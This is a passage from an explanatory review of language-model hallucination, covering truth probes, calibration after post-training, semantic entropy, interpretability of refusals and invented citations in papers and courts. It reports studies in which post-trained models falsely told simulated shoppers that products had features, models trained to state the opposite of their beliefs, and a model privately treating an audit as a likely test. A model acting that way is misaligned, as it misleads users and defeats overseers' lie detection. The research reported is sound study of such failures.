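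When "No" meant correct, the models' own verdicts had an AUROC of 0.617, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the corrected probe reached 0.781. For the question about incorrect answers, the figures were 0.665 and 0.802. In another test, the probe was trained to predict a model's ordinary yes-or-no verdicts. In the cases where negating the question led the model to contradict itself, the probe still predicted the original verdict with an AUROC of 0.953, so the model's assessment had stayed the same while its stated verdict changed.

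Jang and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the activity in a middle layer, which made the models more likely to call an answer correct. Random directions had almost no effect, so activity along the probe's direction can influence verdicts. But the probe recovered a model's judgement, which can be wrong, and an AUROC of about 0.8 means that it often was. The failures also came from awkward instructions, and saying "Yes" instead of "No" under an unfamiliar code is a different mistake from inventing a birthday. Jang and colleagues say that researchers still need to test open-ended judgements and longer texts.

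### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small open models, because outside researchers can't read the internal activity of commercial ones. The largest model Marks and Tegmark tested had 70 billion parameters, and the largest Jang and colleagues tested had 32 billion. None of these studies covers the strongest current models or those trained to reason at length before answering.

Truth seems to become easier to detect in models as they grow. Marks and Tegmark found that the directions separating true from false statements were opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model, but that both kinds separated along a common direction in the 70-billion one. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the models to lie, all four worked better on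 more capable models.

However, Cooney also tested 13 models that had learned in training to say the opposite of what they believed. Cooney chose models whose written reasoning revealed their beliefs, so that the beliefs could be checked. The detectors that used internal activity or token probabilities did much worse on these models. A detector that read the written reasoning was still 82% accurate (averaged over lies and honest statements), partly because of how the models were chosen. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

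Anthropic has developed a tool that describes its models' internal activity in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn a model's activations, which are lists of numbers, into text, and another to rebuild the numbers from that text. A more accurate reconstruction indicates that the text kept more of the original information. The researchers used the tool when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model represented its situation as a likely test but this didn't appear in its output.

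The tool's descriptions contain hallucinations. If a passage mentions a dynasty, the tool may wrongly report that the passage names a particular king. It is therefore poorly suited to checking whether a model has the right date or dose, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens instead of relying on single details. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect internal activity, because more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

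### What this means for the three views

It is hard to maintain that nothing in a language model responds to truth, at least for simple facts. Hicks, Humphries and Slater saw little reason to think that ChatGPT's outputs are connected to any internal representation, but Marks and Tegmark found that shifting a model's activations along a direction learned from statements about cities changed its verdicts on statements about Spanish. Their experiments don't rule out that models represent what people generally accept rather than what is true, so someone who thinks models are indifferent to truth can still defend that view. The experiments also don't affect the version of the view that rests on models having no attitudes.

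Unassociated hallucinations fit the statistical view well. They are guesses about subjects on which the model has learned little, and they can be detected from the model's internal activity. They made up 84% of Llama's errors in the study by Cheang and colleagues. Scoring rules that penalize wrong answers should therefore reduce them. Associated hallucinations are a harder case, because a model can abstain selectively only if something distinguishes its errors from its knowledge. Under the statistical view, they can be attributed to misleading patterns in the training text, but the view can't be used to predict how common they will be.

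Jang and colleagues found judgements in models that stayed the same while the models' stated verdicts changed, which supports the partial-tracking view. The view also correctly predicts that truth directions differ between subjects and tasks. But it implies that models often have the right answer when they state a falsehood, and these experiments don't establish that for ordinary questions. When Llama says Obama was born in Chicago, it may also have learned that he was born in Honolulu, but Cheang and colleagues' probes found little sign that it was making a mistake.

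## Do models know when they are guessing, and do they say so?

A model's confidence could distinguish its guesses about unfamiliar subjects from what it knows if it were less confident when guessing and its wording reflected the difference. Either condition can fail, and post-training affects both.

### The probability of an answer

A model's confidence is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions, because the model gives a probability to each of the letters A to D. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on such questions. They also had models write free answers and then judge whether each was true. The probability a model gave to "True", called P(True), was a useful guide to whether the answer was right. The team then trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether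 they would answer it correctly. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of question, but were badly calibrated there.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that post-training can make calibration worse. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the model's expected calibration error, which is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, grew from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 afterwards.

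*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same effect in six open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Post-training raised accuracy on MMLU by 3.7 points on average, but also raised calibration error by 13.1 points. The chat format, which marks some text as the user's and some as the assistant's, added another 2.7 points to the error.

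People usually ask chatbots open-ended questions, not multiple-choice ones. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 22,267 trivia questions before and after post-training, taking the average probability of an answer's tokens as its confidence. Before post-training, Mistral-7B was right 96% of the time when its confidence was at least 95%. Afterwards, more than twice as many of its answers reached that level, but only 75% of them were right.

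Across the five models, the number of wrong answers with at least 95% confidence rose 10-fold to 35-fold. The exact size of the rise is uncertain, because the paper has two counts for Qwen3-8B, one showing a 35-fold rise and the other a 10-fold rise. The chat format explains only part of the rise. When Huang and colleagues removed the format, the post-trained models they retested still made at least four times as many of these errors as the base models.

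Preference training may explain some of the rest. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that a model with 2.8 billion parameters concentrated its probability on fewer options as this training went on. This does no harm when the options are different ways to describe a picture, but it turns an uncertain guess into a confident one when they are possible birthdays for the same person.

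After post-training, a model's probabilities still carry information about whether its answers are right. The post-trained Mistral model was right only 31% of the time when its confidence was below 95%, compared with 75% when its confidence was higher. Kadavath and colleagues also largely corrected a post-trained model's calibration by raising its temperature, a setting that flattens all its probabilities by the same rule. If a model's confidence is too high throughout but in roughly the right order, it is still lower when the model is guessing, and developers only have to scale it down.

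For models that reason before answering, the result also depends on when researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, a Qwen model's confidence was a weak guide to correctness at the start of its reasoning. It became a good guide later, because confidence in correct and incorrect reasoning diverged once the model had committed to an approach.

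### Agreement among repeated answers

The probability of a written answer depends on its wording as well as its content. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" split the probability among them, so each can have a low probability even if the model gives almost none to any other city.

Farquhar and colleagues got round this problem in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which Nature published in 2024. Their method samples several answers to the same question and uses a language model to group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. In the simplest version, the semantic entropy is

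SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the answers in group i.

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked where Brenda Johnston was born. Five answers mean Portland, including "Portland" and "She was born in Portland". Three mean Chicago and two mean Denver. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32, or 1.03. If all ten answers meant Portland, it would be 0, and if each named a different city, it would be ln 10, or 2.30. A measure that counted wordings instead of meanings would also give 2.30 if all ten answers meant Portland but each was worded differently.

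Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings. They designed the method to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. It can't catch errors that the model learned in training and so repeats every time.

Post-training may make such repeated errors more common. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that a post-trained model had got wrong with high confidence, the same invented name came back in 68.4% of cases. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models but only 0.51 on the post-trained ones, barely better than chance. However, Farquhar and colleagues obtained their 0.79 with models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions, so the method can work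 on some post-trained models and questions and fail on others.

### Why consistency is evidence of truth tracking but not proof

If a model's answer depends on a fact it has learned, the answer should be the same each time, whereas a blind guess can vary. Agreement among repeated answers is therefore evidence that something is determining the answer, though it may not be a learned fact.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often wrong answers also agree. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. When asked again, it repeats 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. That makes 57 right and 16 wrong, so a repeated answer has a 78% chance of being right. If the model repeated wrong answers as often as right ones, the chance would be 60%, the same as without the check. In the painkiller test, GPT-5.6-terra was much closer to this second case than its users would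 want.

A misconception in the training text, or a misleading association such as the one between Obama and Chicago, can also make a model give the same wrong answer every time. Repeating a question doesn't show whether the answer would change if the facts did.

For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks to see whether their answers stayed consistent. It scored the answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliably accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But in a few cases chatbots clearly failed to give consistent answers, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

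If a chatbot is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday about something that hasn't changed, ignorance probably doesn't explain the error, although a chatbot that searches the web may have found a better page on Monday. Asking the same question repeatedly would not reveal some of the other errors that Full Fact found. Chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot could, for example, consistently give last year's benefit rate after the rate had changed.

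Google DeepMind released a test in November 2026 that counts consistency only when the answers are also right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 easy questions in 136 families of four closely related ones. For one question, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. To pass a family under the strict score, a model must answer correctly and consistently across repeated attempts and the related questions.

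The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. With four attempts they could solve every family, but under the strict score they passed only 85.8% on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. For the weakest model, the gap between the two scores was 80 percentage points.

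The leading models were therefore able to answer these questions but sometimes failed to, as the partial-tracking view predicts. But the test is less informative about factual knowledge than its name suggests, since 73% of the wrong answers were to questions about what is in a picture. Kelly and colleagues also kept an initial question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four attempts, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions.

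### Confidence stated in words

Chatbot users normally have only a model's wording to go on. To find out whether models can state their confidence accurately, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took MMLU questions and asked about each of the four options separately. The models had to give either a percentage or a phrase from "very low" to "very high". Averaged over the six models, the calibration errors were as follows:

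| Measure of confidence | Before post-training | After post-training, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 |

An error of 0.61 is very large. Only one option in four is right, so a model that replied "86%" to every option would have the same error. Earlier work had found that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their answer probabilities. In all six models here, the stated percentages were worse calibrated than P(True) for the same options. The models' probabilities contained information about which answers were right that their stated percentages did not convey.

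The models also expressed more confidence in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is. This improves calibration, but some of the improvement would come from anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence.

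An answer's truth doesn't depend on who gave it, so these statements of confidence partly reflect something other than the evidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that sycophancy can also distort them.

### How a half-known name leads to a fabrication

A model can also show that it doesn't know something by declining to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. They replaced parts of the model with an approximation built from features, patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognizable concept, and followed how the features strengthened or weakened one another.

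The researchers found that the model refuses to answer by default. When a user asks a question, features associated with being unable to answer become active. If the question contains a familiar name, other features that respond to known people and things suppress the refusal. The model therefore answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it answered that it didn't know, because nothing suppressed the refusal. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

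The model can fabricate an answer when it lacks the requested fact but a name in the question is familiar. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, so the model produced a plausible title from the same field even though it couldn't correctly recall one of his papers.

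The model's refusal therefore depends on whether it recognizes the name, not on whether it has learned enough about the person to answer. A model that has often read a name has usually learned something about the person too. It is most likely to recognize a name without knowing the answer when the person is moderately well known. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that confident errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month.

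In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues found similar signals for known and unknown names in Google's open Gemma 2 models. By changing these signals, they could make the models refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent details about unfamiliar ones. But the detailed account of the default refusal comes from one model, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

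### What a model estimates and what it asserts

Post-training could make a model worse at estimating what is true, or it could leave the estimate alone and weaken its influence on what the model asserts. To measure the second effect, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, proposed a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the probability that a model gives to a statement (its internal belief) and whether it asserts the statement. They read the probability from the model's answer to a multiple-choice question.

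Suppose a model estimates a 90% probability that each of five phones has a certain feature, and 10% for each of five others. If it tells customers that only the first five have the feature, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for four of the other five, r falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. If it makes the claim equally often for both groups, the index is 1. A model that always asserted the opposite of its estimate would have an r of −1 and an index of 0, because its claims, like a liar's, would still depend on its estimates.

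Liang and colleagues tested two small Llama models as assistants in a simulated shop, before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The user wanted a particular feature but could see only the prices. The assistant had a table of product details, in which the cheapest product either had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it.

Where the table showed that the product lacked the feature, Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before the training and 67.9% afterwards. Where the table had no entry, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The association between what the table showed and what the model claimed, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269, and the index rose by 0.285.

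Missing knowledge can't explain the false claims about absent features, because the model had been given the correct entry. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made the model less committed to reporting the truth and had much less effect on its estimate of what was true. This is strong evidence for the partial-tracking view. It also counts against the idea that language models are wholly indifferent to truth from the start, because if the model's claims had never depended on the facts, training could not have reduced that dependence. After the training, though, the model came much closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter.

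The experiment shows that preference training can have this effect, but not that it always does. A shop assistant that earns its reward before the customer has used the product has an unusually strong incentive to exaggerate. The index also relies on multiple-choice probabilities, which post-training distorts, so part of the rise could come from a worse estimate. Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. When Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to reason first, it used more empty rhetoric and more statements that were literally true but misleading.

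### How people judge confident answers

After the training in the shop experiment, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating for satisfaction. Yet statements that were true but misleading harmed their purchases nearly twice as much as before. Liang and colleagues give the example of an adviser who praises a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks, an omission that a count of false statements would miss.

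In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people language models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match each model's internal confidence, people were better at judging which answers to trust.

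Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested a similar change in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). In their experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect.

Confident wording is only one reason people trust wrong answers. The second International AI Safety Report (February 2026), as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, found that people follow incorrect automated advice partly because they "overlook cues signalling errors" and partly because they think the system's judgement is better than their own.

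People seem to become more careful after encountering errors, but only if they notice them. YouGov's survey *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* found that 21% of people who said they often encountered hallucinations when looking up facts rated their trust in chatbots at six out of ten or higher. The figure was 35% among those who said they rarely or never encountered them. Some of the second group may have used better models or asked easier questions, but others may have encountered just as many hallucinations without recognizing them.

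## Are invented references disappearing as models improve?

A wrong date or dose can be hard to spot quickly, but anyone can search for a paper that a chatbot cites. Researchers have therefore counted invented references more thoroughly than most other hallucinations, and their results seem to conflict. The newest models hardly ever invent a reference in tests, yet invented references became more common in published papers between 2023 and early 2026.

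### How a model assembles a false reference

Suppose a user wants a paper on whether naps improve memory in older people and asks a chatbot that has no search tool. The model writes the reference from left to right, and each part has to fit only the text before it. The model might start with a surname that is common in sleep research and continue with a title that suits both the surname and the question. It then adds a journal that publishes such papers and a recent year. The probability of the whole reference is

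p(reference) = p(author) × p(title | author) × p(journal | author, title) × p(year | author, title, journal),

where the vertical bar means "given". If the four probabilities are 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.25, their product is 0.002. Each part is a reasonable choice, but this exact combination would come up only once in 500 attempts, so a second request would probably bring a different reference. No step checks whether the four parts belong to the same paper.

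The same procedure gives correct references to famous papers, because the training text repeats their authors and titles together so often that, after the first few words, the right continuation has a probability close to 1. For an obscure paper on sleep, the model may have learned only who writes about sleep and what titles in that field sound like.

Published examples of invented references often combine parts from different places. Fortune (2026) reports that some false references in papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, blended the titles and author lists of several real papers, while others had an invented author, title and journal. One example from GPTZero, the company whose detection software found them, has the title of a real paper on web-browsing agents. It lists the authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and its identifier leads to a different article.

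Zhao and colleagues found similar signs on a much larger scale. Authors named in invented references were 22.2% less likely than other cited authors to match an existing researcher's profile. Those who did match had 68.8% more publications than authors named in comparable real references. A model that produces names because they are frequent in its training text would name prolific authors more often.

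### A test with a yes-or-no answer

A grader can check whether a cited work exists without expertise in medicine or law, but researchers still have to decide how to count references that are partly right. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, 2024) counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. By that rule, 39.6% of GPT-3.5's references, 28.6% of GPT-4's and 91.4% of those from Google's Bard were hallucinated. A study that checks only titles would accept the reference to John Doe and Jane Smith, because a paper with that title exists.

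Failing to find a work also doesn't prove that it is invented. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check references, reports that just over half of its valid references have no DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles. The records of three major AI conferences have none. A checker that treats a missing DOI as suspicious will therefore flag many real references.

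### The 2023 test repeated on newer models

In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write brief literature reviews and searched for each work it cited. With GPT-3.5, 55% of the citations were fake. According to IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy, the figure for GPT-4 in the same study was 18%.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models as part of retesting 50 widely cited findings about language models. They used 20 models released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they repeated the original set-up and fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with the models' release dates. They call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains by September 2026.

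Fabricated references are among the 22 findings that have expired. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely produced one, although some models still do. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate for the best current models as at or approaching zero. That is a stronger result than expiry implies. If the effect is simply the share of fake citations, the finding could expire with the trend line still at 11%, a fifth of 55%. Queen and Zou also found that some related problems, including hallucinations in niche subjects and invented names of software packages, have weakened without expiring.

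Other figures from 2026 look much worse. IntuitionLabs cites the preprint *GhostCite*, which measured hallucination rates between 14% and 95% across 13 models. The choice of model can account for differences this large, as it did in the Thai law test *NitiBench+*.

Published tests also tend to describe old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that in 2026 the median model was 531 days old when the results appeared online. Turner gives the example of an April 2026 study that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from GPT-4o, released in 2024.

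### Two audits of published papers

Zhao and colleagues audited papers in three archives of preprints, which researchers post before peer review, and in PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles. They first looked up each reference's title in an index built from two large databases and found matches for 95.1%. A language model then removed references to anything other than academic works. The team corrected titles that its software had misread and searched Google Scholar for those that still had no match.

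Some of the remaining references were real works that the databases lacked. Instead of classifying them one by one, Zhao and colleagues used the years before chatbots as a baseline. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, and they attribute only the later increase to hallucination. Misprints and missing records should affect both periods about equally, so they drop out of the estimate. The method can show roughly how many references are invented without showing that any particular one is. By August 2025, the estimates were as follows:

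| Archive | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

To reach the figure of 146,932 for all of 2025, Zhao and colleagues assumed that these trends continued until December.

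Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues instead examined individual references, in a letter published in The Lancet in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), they checked 97.1 million references and identified 4,406 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

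The team used several stages of checks, including screening by a language model, to tell fabrications from misprints and shortened titles, and human reviewers then validated the results. Topaz told Lin in an interview in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026) that the system was 91% accurate. This figure can hardly apply to all 97.1 million references, because a 9% error rate would have produced millions of false alarms. If it applies to the 4,406 references the system flagged, about 400 of them would have been flagged by mistake. Those mistakes wouldn't explain a tenfold rise in affected papers unless they had become far more common.

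The audits give different estimates of how common invented references are. Topaz's team found 56.9 per 10,000 papers in early 2026. At about 50 references per paper, that is roughly 0.01% of references, while Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for PubMed Central several months earlier. A likely reason, raised by a reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article, is that Topaz's Lancet audit left out about 23% of references because they had no working identifier. The reader argues that these probably include the most blatant fakes. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could also be too high if authors have begun to cite more works that the databases don't cover. Both audits found the sharpest rise in mid-2024, so there is better evidence for the trend than for either total.

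Mohammad Hosseini, who studies AI ethics at Northwestern University, called the Lancet analysis "simplistic" because it doesn't separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from less important ones. The distinction affects both how much harm the fabrications do and the argument over how journals should respond. Two former editors of medical journals want every affected paper retracted, but Topaz would prefer to correct papers in which one or two invented references are incidental. In the worst case his team found, 18 of 30 references were fake.

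Hosseini's objection does not affect the count, but Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which is known for its systematic reviews of medical evidence, questioned the count directly. The letter gives few details of how the team designed its AI system and corrected its errors, so the result is hard for others to check.

### Why published fabrications rose while models improved

The audits mostly cover papers written before the newest models existed. Topaz says that a biomedical paper usually takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so most papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 would have been submitted between June and November 2025, before GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were available. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025. Neither audit can show whether these models have reduced the number of invented references in new papers.

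This delay doesn't explain why the number rose, because models had been improving since 2023. Topaz uses it to explain why the sharp rise came only in mid-2024, but ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and 200 days later was only the summer of 2023. Zhao and colleagues found that the steepest rise in preprints also began in mid-2024, even though researchers can post preprints without waiting for a journal. They suggest that the rise reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which compile references automatically.

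Invented references can become more common even as models improve, if authors use models more or check their output less. The share of published references that are invented equals the share that models supply, multiplied by the models' fabrication rate and by the share of fabrications that nobody catches. Suppose models supply one reference in 1,000, half of those are invented, and authors miss a tenth of the inventions. Then 0.005% of published references are fake. If models later supply one in 20 and only a tenth of those are invented, but authors miss half of the inventions, the figure rises 50-fold to 0.25%, even though the fabrication rate has fallen to a fifth of what it was.

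These numbers are only an illustration, but there is good evidence that wider use contributed. Zhao and colleagues estimated language model use in each arXiv subfield from the wording of abstracts. Subfields with more use had more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44, and the same was true of individual papers. Most of the growth in invented references came from papers in which a small share of the references had no match. This suggests that many authors accepted a few bad suggestions, rather than that a few authors generated whole papers.

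Older and free models may account for part of the rise, but an audit of papers can't show which model an author used. Senior authors whose arXiv papers contained invented references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors. Zhao and colleagues note that less experienced researchers may have fewer resources and know the literature less well. Having fewer resources could lead them to use cheaper models, and knowing the literature less well would make invented references harder for them to spot, whichever model they used.

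Some authors also use chatbots without search when better tools exist. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Elicit and Undermind and found that almost none were invented. These tools retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. A general web search, however, can find fake references that earlier authors have cited. Tay (2025) explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar creates a record for a cited work even if it can't find the document. An invented paper can therefore gain an entry and a citation count, which may lead both people and chatbots to treat it as real. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024.

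Whichever model wrote it, an invented reference reaches print only if the authors, reviewers and editors all fail to catch it. Topaz became interested in the problem after using a chatbot to polish a commentary. He knew that chatbots hallucinate and checked every reference, but he missed one that the chatbot had invented, and the journal's editor caught it. At NeurIPS in 2025, however, invented references got past three or more reviewers in each of at least 53 papers. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still in the published versions. arXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban for clear signs of unchecked AI output, including hallucinated references.

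### Invented cases in court

Court filings are another measure of what people do with chatbots' references. In the best-known case, Mata v. Avianca, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline filed a brief in 2023 that cited several nonexistent court decisions. One of the lawyers had got them from ChatGPT. He asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Asking ChatGPT was a poor check because the same model produced both answers without looking up the case.

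The researcher Damien Charlotin has since built a database of court decisions about filings with hallucinated material. It held 2,334 cases in November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November, and at that pace the quarter's total would reach about 200.

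Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully after reading about other lawyers' fines, and the database doesn't distinguish between the two causes. The database also depends on referrals and searches, so Charlotin may still find more cases from the latest months. Even so, the decline is the best sign so far that invented references are becoming rarer in actual use as well as in tests. Courts probably catch a larger share of fakes than journals do, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up every case in a brief.

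British figures are too rough to show whether the same is happening there. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, but the Bureau's count also includes undisclosed AI use and witness statements written by AI.

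A British case shows that search doesn't guarantee a real citation. A senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court, and the Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report, which also says that most such errors in 2026 came from people without legal qualifications who represented themselves. According to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), those who filed hallucinated material, including lawyers, had most often used chatbots.

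### Real references that don't support the claim

Suppose a trial found that a drug shortened colds in adults, and a chatbot cites it as evidence that the drug works in children. The paper exists, and the chatbot gives its authors, title and year correctly, so the reference would pass both audits. A reader would have to open the paper to find the mistake. Hosseini calls inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations the "bigger and more important problem", and Zhao and colleagues think real references attached to the wrong claims are more common than invented ones.

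Search doesn't remove this kind of error. Tay reports that the remaining errors in academic search tools are mainly small mistakes in bibliographic details and real papers cited for claims they don't support. The software can copy a title and a DOI from a database, but the language model still writes the sentence that describes what the paper found. Authors misrepresented their sources long before chatbots existed, so to work out how many such misrepresentations come from AI, researchers would need a baseline like the one Zhao and colleagues used. To build it, they would need a reliable way to detect misrepresented sources.

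Hosseini may be too pessimistic about detection. For *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), annotators altered correct citations to misrepresent the cited work in different ways, and models from four families tried to classify the results. The models found it harder to identify the exact kind of error than to tell whether a citation was right or wrong. On the easier task, scores exceeded 89% on macro-F1, a measure that accounts for missed errors and false alarms and gives correct and incorrect citations equal weight. But most of the examples come from machine learning, and deliberate distortions may be easier to spot than accidental ones. The researchers have not yet tested the models in real peer review.

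### What the decline shows

A fall in invented references could mean that models have learned more real references, that they have learned to abstain, or that developers have given them search. Tay's results show that search is enough to cause such a fall when software checks each reference. The bibliographic details in such a tool come from outside the model, so its low error rate is weak evidence about the model itself.

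Search can't be the whole explanation, because some models also do well from memory. In the Thai law test, Gemini 4 Carbon almost never invented a citation, even without looking anything up. Abstention alone can't explain this either, because the model gave thousands of citations. But a country's statutes are a much smaller body of text than the world's scientific papers, so it is easier for a model to learn which statutes exist.

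*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested whether models could recognize papers from their titles alone, using 60 papers submitted to ICLR, another large AI conference, and 20 invented titles. Claude Opus 5.5 recognized 28 of the real papers and Claude Fable 5.2 recognized 24. Opus 5.5 named a first author for 27 papers and Fable 5.2 for 24, all correctly. Neither model claimed to recognize any of the invented titles. The older Claude Opus 4.6 recognized only one of the real papers, perhaps because its training data contained less about them.

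The newer models had therefore learned that some of these papers exist, and they didn't claim to recognize the invented ones. Opus 5.5 was more likely to recognize prominent papers. It recognized 10 of the 15 that the conference had chosen for oral presentation, but only 4 of those that their authors had withdrawn. We would expect this if recognition depends on how often the training text mentions a paper. A model that wrongly recognized up to about 14% of invented titles could have got a perfect score by luck, because the test included only 20 of them.

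Recognizing a title is also easier than producing a reference. It corresponds to the question "Is it valid?" in Kalai and colleagues' theorem, and a model that answers this question well can still invent a reference if its training rewards giving one. In Naboulsi's test of open models, fabrication was far more common after post-training, so the rate can change greatly while the pretraining stays the same. To tell whether a newer model knows more references or just abstains more often, researchers could switch off search and count the real references it gives as well as the fakes. A model that had only learned to abstain would produce fewer fakes but no more real references than before.

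Hosseini and David Resnik, an ethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, predicted that fabricated citations would persist because hallucination is "inextricably linked to how LLMs operate". GPT-6.1 Sol still writes references one token at a time, as GPT-3.5 did, but it rarely invents them. Generating text this way makes fabrication possible but doesn't determine how often it happens.

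## Do wrong medical answers come from missing knowledge?

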